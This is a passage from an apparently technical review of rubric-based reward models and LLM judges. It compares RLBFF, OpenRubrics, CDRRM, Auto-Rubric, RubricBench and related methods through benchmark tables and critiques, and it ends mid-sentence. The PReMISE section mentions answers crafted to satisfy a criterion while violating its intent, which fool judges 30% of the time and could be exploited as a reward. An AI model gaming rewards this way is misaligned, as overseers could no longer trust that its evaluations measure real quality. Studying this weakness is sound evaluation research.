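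People also choose for different reasons on different sites. Wang and colleagues note that the most upvoted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while the most upvoted answer on StackExchange's mathematics site tends to be the most correct. Their system, RLBFF, therefore derives criteria from people's written feedback on responses, whereas OpenRubrics, CDRRM and Auto-Rubric start from pairs of responses in which one was preferred.

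### RLBFF: turning comments into yes-or-no principles

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published RLBFF (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback) in September 2025. They used HelpSteer3-Feedback, an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two answers, and up to three comments on each answer. A comment is typically 50 to 250 words long.

They extracted principles from the comments in four steps:

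1. DeepSeek-V3 read each comment and listed the principles behind it. For every principle it quoted a supporting passage and stated whether the answer satisfied the principle: "yes", "no" or "partially".
2. A program looked for each quotation in the comment and removed the 2.2% of principles whose quotations did not match.
3. The researchers dropped "helpfulness" and every principle marked "partially" (13.8%), since "partially" could mean 10% or 90%.
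4. They kept a principle only if the other annotators of the same answer had mentioned something similar.

In their example, a commenter approves of a code fix but wants a note beside the changed line in the code. This becomes "includes inline comments: no". DeepSeek-V3 reads only the comment, not the prompt or the answer, so its own view of the code is unlikely to get mixed in. In early trials without the quotations, it often listed principles that the comment did not support.

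The agreement test removed far more than the other steps. Annotators use different words for one idea, such as "correctness" and "accuracy of information", so the researchers had an embedding model turn each principle into a vector. The similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 when the meanings are close. A principle survived if every other annotator had at least one principle with a similarity above 0.8. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 if the three annotators' versions count as one.

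Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the quirks of individual annotators, and they accepted that this would remove many correct principles too. The principles that remain are reasons several people thought to mention, and these tend to be general. Among the 1,414 distinct principles, 55% are single words and another 35% have three, as in "clarity of guidance". If one annotator noticed that an answer about ice gave the wrong figure for its expansion, while the other two discussed only its style, the error would be left out of the data. The researchers required annotators to agree on the topic, but don't mention requiring them to agree on the "yes" or "no".

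Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the comments. The majority agreed with the extraction in all but 14 cases (88.9%), though the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447). The principles are therefore mostly faithful to the comments. This check can't establish whether a comment gives the real reason for a judgement, because people sometimes justify a judgement after making it.

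### A score for one answer under one principle

The reward model reads a prompt $x$, one answer $y$ and one principle $p$, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The score is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$r(x,y,p)=\log \Pr(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,p)-\log \Pr(\text{No}\mid x,y,p)$$

The model has learned to output only "Yes" or "No", so their probabilities add up to almost exactly 1. If $q$ is the probability of "Yes", the score is $r=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, or equivalently $\sigma(r)=q$. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6.

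This score is the model's confidence that the answer satisfies the principle, so it is meaningful by itself, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. To choose between two answers, the model scores each separately and a program compares the scores, so an answer's position can't affect its score.

Wang and colleagues trained two versions. The scalar one starts from Llama 3.3 70B and takes less than a tenth of a second per task, because it computes the score from a single word. They call it the first scalar reward model that accepts a user's principles, although SALMON's reward model took principles as input in 2023. The generative version starts from Qwen3-32B. They used GRPO to train it to reason before it answers, and it takes more than 100 times as long as the scalar version.

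For comparison, they trained a Bradley-Terry model on the same prompts and answers, using preference labels instead of principles.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| RLBFF, scalar | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| RLBFF, generative | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B reasoning version | 83.9 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 83.1 | 81.5 | 62.6 |

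The scalar version's gain on RM-Bench comes mainly from the hard pairs. On easy pairs, where length and formatting favour the right answer, it scores 85.5, below the Bradley-Terry model's 89.2. A judge that stopped using presentation as a shortcut would show this pattern, since the shortcut works on easy pairs and fails on hard ones.

However, part of the gain may come from hints in the principles. The researchers chose a principle for each part of each benchmark. On RM-Bench's safety items, the RLBFF model received "safety compliance" for requests that an assistant should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for requests that it should answer. The Bradley-Terry model received no such hint about which requests were dangerous, and it scored 91.4 on safety, against 96.9 for the scalar RLBFF model. A user who knows what they want can fairly supply such a principle, but the comparison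 then measures the effect of the principle as well as the training data.

The researchers list the principle "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning items, but this looks like a mistake because those items have objectively correct answers. The generative version chose correctly in 85.7% of these pairs. It can hardly have done so by considering ethics, so it probably judged correctness and made little use of the principle. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model follows principles. Wang and colleagues test that ability separately with their PrincipleBench.

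Raising or lowering the agreement threshold from 0.8 also reduces scores. A threshold of 0.7 leaves 95,000 principles, and the scalar version scores 72.3 on JudgeBench. A threshold of 0.9 leaves 11,000, and it scores 73.7. RM-Bench scores fall by less than two points in both cases. The extra data at 0.7 did not make up for weaker agreement, though a difference of four points on JudgeBench is only 14 pairs.

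### OpenRubrics: comparing the winner with the loser

Most preference datasets have no comments. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore show a language model both answers and which one was preferred, and have it write a rubric that explains the choice.

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, first copies explicit requirements from the prompt as "hard rules", such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. It then lists specific ways the chosen answer is better and rewrites each one as a general "principle" without names or facts. For instance, if the chosen answer correctly called Zeus a myth, the rubric can't mention Zeus and might instead require factual accuracy. Finally, a language model judges the pair with the rubric in its prompt. If the verdict differs from the label, the researchers discard the rubric.

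This produced a dataset of about 35,600 examples. The researchers used data of this kind to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one as a rubric writer and one as a judge. Together they form Rubric-RM, the system that Rubric-ARM later surpassed. GPT-4.1 mini was given both answers when it wrote the training rubrics, but the trained rubric writer gets only the prompt, so it has to predict which qualities will separate the answers.

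Models, rather than people, made many of the choices in the data. For the science and medical questions, language models wrote the answers and two scalar reward models ranked them. A rubric for such a pair is a guess at why a scalar model scored one answer higher, possibly because of its length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets.

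Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 across ten test sets, compared with 57.7 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote a rubric and then judged by it. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the filter and the contrast between answers. But Rubric-RM also learned by imitating stronger models, and this comparison doesn't separate the three effects.

Another of their comparisons isolates the rubric better, because the judge stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the test pairs directly, and then with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini:

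| Test set | Direct | With rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.2 | 42.5 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, general preferences | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| RewardBench, Chat | 89.6 | 79.6 |
| Average of all ten | 64.9 | 71.3 |

The rubrics helped most with precise instructions, where a hard rule can restate what the prompt requires. In one example, a user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without rubrics chose a longer, more detailed answer that broke the limit. Rubric-RM wrote the limit down as a rule and chose the answer that followed it. The rubrics added only 1.1 points on general preferences, where the reasons are harder to guess from the prompt, and made results worse on the ordinary Chat pairs.

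### CDRRM: describing the answers before writing the rubric

Liu, Yang and colleagues argued in *CDRRM* (March 2026) that a model that writes a rubric in one step falls back on stock criteria. In CDRRM, a large model, Qwen3-235B, first describes each of the two answers. It picks the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety, and for each one quotes the relevant requirement from the prompt and the relevant passage from the answer. It then compares the two descriptions and writes a short rubric from the differences. The researchers used 3,000 examples from OpenRubrics and applied the same filter, keeping a rubric if it led to the labelled choice.

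They tested three approaches with Qwen3-8B:

| Approach | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| CDRRM | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The CDRRM judge in this table was not fine-tuned and was only given the rubrics. The rubric writer needed little training data. Its mean score was 85.6 with 1,000 examples and 86.0 with 12,000. Fine-tuning the judge as well raised the score to 87.0.

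When in use, CDRRM's rubric writer reads both answers, whereas Rubric-RM's reads only the prompt. In one example where this matters, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a single complete paragraph, and the other is a long report with headings and bullet points that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B chose the report and praised its detail. CDRRM's rubric required that the summary not be "cut off mid-sentence" and that it contain no unrequested headings or bullet points. With this rubric, the judge chose the paragraph.

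The verdict is right, but both rules describe faults of the losing answer. The model that wrote the rubric had in effect already picked the winner, and the judge confirmed its choice. Some of CDRRM's advantage over a judge with no rubric may therefore come from a second model's assessment of the answers rather than from better criteria. This helps accuracy but is less useful to someone who wants to read the criteria in advance or apply them to other answers.

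Liu and colleagues also tested whether existing rubrics are too long, since most of those they examined had at least seven criteria. They deleted one to three criteria at random from the training rubrics and retrained the judge. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, but the result would look the same if the judge made little use of the rubric. According to *Rubricon* (2026), experts write longer rubrics than the OpenRubrics method produces on three of the four datasets tested. On HealthBench conversations, for example, physicians' rubrics average 14.7 criteria and the method's average 7.9.

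### Auto-Rubric: five themes from 70 pairs

OpenRubrics and CDRRM generate a new rubric for every prompt. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese companies Alibaba and Ant Group, looked for one short rubric that would work for all prompts. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* describes their method, Auto-Rubric, which involves no training.

The method starts with single pairs of responses. For each pair, a language model proposes a rubric that explains the choice, and a judge applies the rubric to the same pair. If the verdict is wrong, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. On pairs from HelpSteer3, which people had labelled, the judge reproduced 86.1% of the labels with the first rubrics and 95.8% after revision. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's scores follow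 more consistent patterns than people's.

The next step removes duplicates. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, and a program selects a set $R$ that scores highly on a measure called the *coding rate*:

$$C(R)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E^\top E\Big)$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ sets how finely the measure distinguishes meanings. If two criteria have vectors of length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, and $\varepsilon^2=\tfrac12$, the determinant is $4-c^2$. The coding rate is then 0.69 if the criteria are unrelated ($c=0$) and 0.55 if they are identical ($c=1$). The program adds whichever criterion raises the rate most, so it pairs "check the facts" with "be concise" rather than "be accurate".

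Pairs arrive in batches of ten, and the process stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing. On HelpSteer3 it stopped after 70 of the 4,626 pairs. A model then organised the criteria into five themes, each with specific tips. Xie and colleagues measured how often each theme favours one answer (coverage), how often it then favours the right one (precision), and how much accuracy falls without it:

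| Theme | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Loss without it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Comprehensiveness | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Strict adherence | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Narrative fidelity | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

The rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 74.4 to 80.9. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.2. In a separate test, choosing criteria at random instead of by coding rate lowered the score by 3.2 points, and leaving out the revisions lowered it by 2.4.

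The comparison of 70 pairs with 26 million is less dramatic than it sounds, because Qwen3-8B had already learned a great deal about good answers before it received the rubric, and the 70 pairs only helped to select standards that a language model could already generate. It also mattered little whose choices Auto-Rubric learned from. With a larger judge, rubrics from HelpSteer3's human labels averaged 89.07 across four benchmarks, and those from GPT-4's labels averaged 89.10. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the method captures fundamental preferences, but the scores would also be similar if the rubrics mainly prompted the judge to apply general standards and contained little specific to whoever made the choices.

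An outside audit, *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), gives Auto-Rubric some support. It compared six methods of producing general rubrics, including its own, on four preference datasets. Judges that used Auto-Rubric's criteria agreed with 68.7% of the choices, the best result in the main comparison. The researchers also had a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its intent. These fooled the judge 30% of the time under Auto-Rubric's criteria. That was again the best result, but it is still a high rate for a reward that a policy might learn to exploit.

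### How a false reason passes the filter

OpenRubrics, CDRRM and Auto-Rubric all check a new rubric against the pair it came from and keep it if the verdict matches the label. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same check to multimodal generation. Rubric-ARM, by Xu and colleagues, goes further and uses the match as a training reward. The check catches rubrics that favor the wrong response, but it is much weaker at catching rubrics that favor the right response for the wrong reason.

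Suppose a labeller wants answers that explain the physical mechanism, and makes these two choices:

| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why does ice float? | 60 words on how the open lattice makes ice less dense | "Ice is less dense than liquid water." |
| Why is the sky blue? | "Air scatters blue light more than red." | 60 words on the sky's colours from dawn to dusk, with no cause |

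A model that sees the ice pair might write "prefer the answer that explains the mechanism" or "prefer the longer answer". Both rubrics select the 60-word answer, so both pass the filter. The length rubric would fail on the sky pair, but the filter never tests it there. For the sky pair, the model might write "be concise", which also passes. The dataset then contains one rubric that favours length and another that opposes it, even though neither is the labeller's reason.

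OpenRubrics uses a lenient version of the filter for prompts with several ranked answers. It keeps a rubric that gives the right verdict on at least half of the pairs, then drops the pairs the rubric got wrong. Four answers make six pairs, so three correct verdicts are enough. If each verdict were an independent coin toss, a rubric would pass 66% of the time. Much of the data, including UltraFeedback, has only two answers per prompt, so a coin toss would pass half the time.

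A capable judge makes the filter even weaker, because it can reach the right verdict without using the rubric. In CDRRM's tests, Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 79.7% of RewardBench pairs with no rubric. If it ignored a meaningless rubric on similar pairs, that rubric would pass about four times in five. A stricter filter would compare the judge's verdicts with and without the rubric, and credit the rubric only for the improvement.

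*C2* (2026) suggests that a model can easily write a rubric favoring either response in a pair. Its researchers had language models write rubrics for 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They found at least one rubric that helped a judge reach the label and at least one that misled it for 4,903 pairs with one model and 4,648 with another. A model could therefore probably write a rubric to support a wrong label, and the filter would keep that rubric. C2 includes the misleading rubrics in the judge's training.

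Auto-Rubric's figures also show that explaining one choice is easier than predicting others. After revision, 95.8% of its rubrics reproduced the choice they came from, but the five final themes have precisions between 59% and 68% on new pairs. Some of this drop is expected, because each theme covers only one quality and the better answer need not be better in every way.

The problem also occurs outside rubrics. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an attempt to label public comments on proposed regulations as successful or not. The researchers first counted a comment as successful if any matching response from the agency reported a change. Comments with more matching responses had more chances to succeed, so the number of responses alone predicted this label with a score of 0.695. The score fell to 0.589 for the majority-vote label that replaced it.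 The researchers warn that a label that tracks its target through a "side channel" will pass casual inspection but fail a targeted audit. For example, a label for quality can track it through length.

One remedy is to test each criterion on many pairs. Roy and colleagues observe that even when length differs in many pairs, it may favour the preferred answer only about half the time. Their method scores both answers in each pair on every criterion, and drops a criterion if the preferred answer doesn't score higher often enough. A length rule that is right half the time would pass a test on one pair half the time, but with a threshold of 70 pairs in 100, it would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. This selection raised the average accuracy of judges that used the method's own criteria from 65.0% to 68.6% across the four datasets.

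Testing on more pairs doesn't help if the whole dataset leans the same way. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time, "prefer the longer answer" passes easily. It describes the choices accurately, but people may have wanted either length itself or something that tends to come with it, such as a fuller explanation. Only pairs that separate the two can settle this. *RubricBench* (2026) collects such pairs for testing. In each one, the rejected answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted, or more confident in tone. Later systems that learn rubrics from pairs, such as *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), have the same problem whenever their training data lacks such pairs.

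Comments allow a more direct check, because a developer can compare the reason a model guesses for a choice with the reason the annotator wrote. HelpSteer3 has both comments and choices for the same prompts and answers. A researcher could have a model guess the reasons from the choices alone, then count how many guesses appear in the comments. Wang and colleagues used the comments and Xie and colleagues used the choices, but neither group reports this test.

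## How far do self-generated criteria fall short of human ones?

Someone who asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents wants one without jargon, even if they don't say so. People infer such requirements easily, and a model that writes its own rubric has to infer them too. To test whether models can, *RubricBench* (March 2026) keeps the judge $J$ fixed and swaps the criteria $p$. The *rubric gap* is how much less accurate a judge is with its own rubric than with a human one.

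### 1,147 pairs that mislead judges

The benchmark's developers took pairs of answers from existing datasets such as HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated.
- The worse answer is longer or looks more polished.
- Model judges reason badly about the pair, making at least two kinds of error, such as inventing a step or losing track of an instruction.

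Chat makes up 36.5% of the 1,147 pairs, coding 23.9%, science and mathematics 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their versions and kept only the criteria they agreed on. A rubric has between 2 and 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. If the prompt is about a walking tour for elderly people, the rubric would include questions about rest breaks and accessible routes.

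Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, and with the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
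| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

The rubric gap is 22 to 28 points for every judge, while a judge's own rubric usually adds only 2 to 7 points over no rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 is the exception, gaining 19 points, but its verdicts without a rubric scored far below the 50 expected from guessing. Reversing all of those verdicts would have scored 61.2, more than any judge in the table reached with its own rubric.

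The gap varies by subject. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, human rubrics raised accuracy from 74.2 to 85.5 on instruction following, where the prompt states most of the requirements. They raised it from 59.0 to 88.2 on code and from 25.3 to 91.3 on safety. Safety has so few pairs that it accounts for less than 5 points of the 27-point overall gap.

### What the generated rubrics left out

In one case, a user asked for "generic java code" to convert SQL queries to queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wanted it "to handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, so the human rubric required the answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The generated rubric required the code to handle "all the cases", and to use a particular code library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. It favoured an answer that claimed to handle everything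 but was only a partial converter, while the human rubric favoured one that explained the problem and offered code for a subset of queries.

A second user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the missing interest rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total. Another prompt was a request for sexualised content about a real singer. The human rubric required a refusal, but the generated rubric checked for the requested details.

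The developers measured how common such omissions are by having a language model match generated criteria to human ones. Recall is the share of human criteria that match one in the generated rubric. The mismatch rate is the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion.

| Method of writing rubrics | Criteria per rubric | Recall (%) | Mismatch rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
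| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

CheckEval has the best recall, and it starts from broad criteria that people selected.

*RubricBench* calls the mismatch rate a "hallucination rate", which is misleading. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. If a human rubric for the ice question includes "says that ice is less dense than water", a generated criterion such as "explains the role of density" would count as hallucinated because it is broader. So would "gives an everyday example", if the annotators hadn't thought of it. When the developers had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each criterion was, it put 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest class, for invented or irrelevant criteria. Models do write more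 pointless criteria than people, but far fewer than 70% of their criteria are pointless.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these figures depend on what counts as a match. It compared generated and expert rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match, was around 0.5 under a lenient definition and as low as 0.1 under a strict one.

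One proposed test doesn't require matching generated criteria to expert ones. A model edits an answer until it meets every generated criterion, and a judge then counts how many more expert criteria the answer meets. Edits based on rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B did not improve answers on the expert criteria, and edits based on rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5 improved them slightly. Edits that made an answer fail the generated criteria substantially lowered its expert score. A generated rubric could therefore detect that an answer had become worse, but an answer that passed it could still lack much of what the experts wanted. This suggests that the main weakness is missing criteria.

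### Why more samples did not help

Sampling more rubrics for each prompt made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 with 4 rubrics and 46.8 with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57. Having the models revise their rubrics didn't help either. Adding criteria drawn at random from the human rubric did help, raising Gemini-3-Flash's score to 75.4 with two criteria and 85.3 with eight.

DeepSeek-GRM, by contrast, gained from voting over several judgements. The difference probably lies in whether the errors vary between samples. Let $q_i$ be the probability that one sampled judgement gets pair $i$ right. A single judgement then scores the average of the $q_i$, while a majority vote over many independent samples scores

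$$\text{the share of pairs with } q_i>\tfrac12$$

With three votes, accuracy rises to 0.78 on a pair with $q_i=0.7$ but falls to 0.22 on a pair with $q_i=0.3$. Voting therefore corrects errors the model makes occasionally and reinforces those it usually makes.

Some of DeepSeek-GRM's errors were slips of this kind. On RubricBench, the right choice in many pairs depends on a requirement that the model omits from its rubric. If it leaves feasibility out of one rubric for the SQL prompt, it will probably leave it out of most of the others. The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because voting added little to DeepSeek-GRM's best single judgement.

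### Wrong verdicts from correct rubrics

Even with human rubrics, the judges stop at about 85%. Two human graders tried 100 of the pairs and scored 92% with the human rubrics, against 83% for Gemini on the same pairs. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from $J$. The developers describe four kinds:

- A judge treats a requirement as optional. A user needed a complete replacement for a function that spaces out planets. The judge noted that one answer didn't contain the whole function, then chose it for its better diagnosis of the problem.
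- A judge changes the priorities. A rubric required both a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Neither answer met the first requirement, so the judge counted criteria and chose the answer that met four out of five.
- A judge adds a criterion. Two answers about drinking water met every item in the rubric, and the judge broke the tie by asking which was closer to healthy habits.
- A judge avoids rejecting an answer. For the SQL prompt, it chose code that compiled, although comments stood in for the conversion logic.

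The second and third cases are partly the rubric's fault. It didn't say what to do when both answers fail a requirement or when both pass everything, even though the judge had to choose one. Weights or a rule for ties would have helped.

The fourth case is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of the SQL prompt, in which the second answer has working code and is the right choice. In the fourth case, the second answer's code is unfinished and the judge is wrong to choose it. Unless the two accounts describe different pairs of answers, one of them must be wrong.

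### What the rubric gap measures

*RubricBench* concludes that models can apply good criteria but can't write them. Human graders' accuracy fell from 92% with human-written rubrics to 61% with Gemini's, which seems to confirm this. But no one graded the pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear how much the human rubrics raised accuracy or how much Gemini's lowered it.

The size of the gap also depends on how the developers chose the pairs. They looked for cases where model judges reason badly, and a model that overlooks a requirement when judging will probably overlook it when writing a rubric. This selection lowers the scores in the first two columns of the table but has no such effect on human rubrics. The gap has to be smaller on more ordinary pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that GPT-OSS-120B averages 87.0 without a rubric across the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench,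 so a perfect rubric could add at most 13 points there.

The same study repeated the three conditions on the RubricBench pairs. Human rubrics again outperformed self-written ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1 with human rubrics and 59.0 with its own. The benefit of self-written rubrics over no rubric did not replicate, as five judges averaged 57.4 without a rubric and 57.3 with their own. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1 without a rubric, compared with 40.2 in the original study, although the two prompts are nearly the same. GPT-5.4, a newer model, also did no better with its own rubrics, scoring 60.3 with them and 61.1 without a rubric.

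The human rubrics may also give the judge information about what the labels reward. The annotators didn't see the answers, so they couldn't base the criteria directly on the preferred one. But in the savings question, the human rubric calls for avoiding a calculation based on guessed figures, which matches the label. Another careful person might prefer an answer that assumes 3%, says so, and gives a total the user can adjust, and the prompt doesn't establish which is better. The safety rubrics likewise include a policy on what to refuse. The developers also tried their rubrics on other answers to check that the criteria separated good ones from bad.

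A rubric can legitimately convey what someone wants, but this means the gap combines two problems. A model may misunderstand the request, or it may understand the request but not know the labellers' conventions. People with no connection to the benchmark could write rubrics for the same prompts to help separate the two. If their rubrics also led to 85% accuracy, the models' problem would be understanding. If accuracy fell well below that, part of the gap would come from conventions.

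### Learning the criteria from preference labels

*Support Vector Rubrics* offers indirect evidence for the role of conventions. Its method uses no human-written rubrics but scores 82.8 on RubricBench, almost the same as the 83.1 that the same judge scores with human rubrics.

It does train on human choices, in the form of 36,591 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of the test pairs. The researchers removed examples that shared a run of 13 words with a test set. This guards against copies of test items, but the training and test labels can still follow the same conventions. The other steps use GPT-OSS-120B, which proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, writes plausible but inferior answers as extra training material, and acts as the judge.

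The result is a bank of 1,024 criteria. To compare two answers, the judge gives each selected criterion $i$ a value $z_i$. It adds 1 if only the first answer passes, subtracts 1 if only the second does, and then adds or subtracts 0.25 for whichever answer is better on that criterion. A small network reads the words of the prompt and assigns each criterion a relevance $\alpha_i(x)$, which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a fixed weight $w_i$. The margin in favour of the first answer is

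$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i$$

Suppose the long answer about ice comes first and two criteria apply. Only the long answer passes "explains the cause", so $z=1.25$. Both answers pass "is concise", but the short one is more concise, so $z=-0.25$. With relevances of 0.7 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and 1, the margin is $1.75-0.075=1.675$, so the long answer wins.

Training minimises $\log(1+e^{-F})$ on the preference pairs, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with $F$ in place of the difference between two scores. The method is therefore close to a scalar reward model that takes verdicts on written criteria as its input, and the preference labels determine how much each criterion counts. Accuracy falls from 82.8 to 64.3 with six selected criteria and equal weights, but is still 81.5 with only the top criterion.

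The method and the human rubrics have similar scores but reach different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. Both are wrong on 42 pairs, compared with about 33 expected if their errors were unrelated. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished, and the method ranked a neat list of suggestions above the revised text because its bank of criteria has no criterion for whether the answer did the task. In another, the human rubric gave credit to a long email with unrequested topics, while the method correctly ranked the short one higher.

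The published counts also give reason to doubt what the method has learned. Coding criteria account for 32 of 45,693 selections on RubricBench, although almost a quarter of the pairs are about code. Safety criteria account for about a third of selections, although 7% of the pairs concern safety. The method still scores 83.4 on code, so it seems to decide many coding pairs by general criteria that happen to agree with the labels, which would be an unreliable basis for judging programs. On the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, it averages 87.2, almost the same as the judge with no rubric, which averages 87.0.

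### Reusing human rubrics from other prompts

If models mainly lacked examples of good rubrics, human rubrics for other prompts should help a lot. In November 2026, *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao) tested this with a system called RubricDuo, using 917 of the human rubrics from RubricBench as a library and the remaining 230 prompts as the test set.

RubricDuo groups criteria by the requirement behind them, such as staying within a budget, because looking up similar prompts isn't enough. Suppose a user wants a hotel for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The rubric for another hotel request might limit the price per night and ignore fees, while a rubric for a restaurant booking might contain the missing check, that the total includes every mandatory charge. RubricDuo drafts a rubric using the relevant groups and a few similar prompts, then refines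 each criterion with examples from the same group.

RubricDuo, which had hundreds of human rubrics from the same benchmark, raised accuracy to 53.34%, from 47.08% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. That 6-point gain closes 22% of the gap to human rubrics. The method trained on preference labels gained 24 points over self-written rubrics. The studies used different test subsets and set-ups, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that data on which answers people chose helps a judge more than examples of how people word their criteria.

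### Training rubrics to agree with one another

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, train a rubric writer without preference labels. The model writes eight rubrics for a prompt. A second model, which stays fixed, writes one answer to satisfy each rubric and then grades every answer by every rubric. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of answer $i$ under rubric $j$, $P_j$ is the highest possible score under that rubric, and $m$ is the number of valid rubrics, the main reward for rubric $i$ is

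$$r_i=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

A rubric earns a high reward when an answer written to satisfy it also scores well under the other rubrics. It earns smaller rewards when its criteria distinguish between the answers and don't duplicate one another.

This training starts with supervised learning, in which the model imitates about 207,000 synthetic rubrics. Chen and colleagues compared how generated and expert rubrics rank eight models' answers to 700 questions on health, finance, law and research. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after imitation and 0.45 after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2 scored 0.43, and Rubric-ARM's rubric writer scored 0.24.

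So agreement among rubrics is informative about quality, though 0.45 is still far from the experts' ranking. The method can't supply a requirement that is missing from all eight rubrics, and it may penalise an answer for meeting a requirement that appears in only one. If seven rubrics for the SQL prompt require complete coverage and the eighth rewards admitting that this is impossible, an answer that admits it scores badly under the seven. The reward also favours broad coverage, because a short answer written for a "be concise" rubric loses points under every rubric that requires more detail. Chen and colleagues' rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's. The team did not test the system on the RubricBench pairs.

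*Rubricon* also avoids preference labels, but involves no training. It samples several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a set of example answers, then adds missing requirements and removes weak criteria. Its scores agree with expert-rubric scores 9% better than those of the best alternative tested. Sampling several rubrics may be worthwhile when there is a way to choose among them.

### Teaching a judge to reject bad rubrics

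*C2* trained two judges, based on Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and used the hard part of RM-Bench to test how self-generated rubrics affect their individual verdicts. For most pairs, adding a self-generated rubric barely changed the probability the judge gave the right answer.

This could mean that the judges ignore rubrics or that good and bad rubrics cancel out. To find out, the researchers had GPT-5 rate five rubrics for each pair and took 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one:

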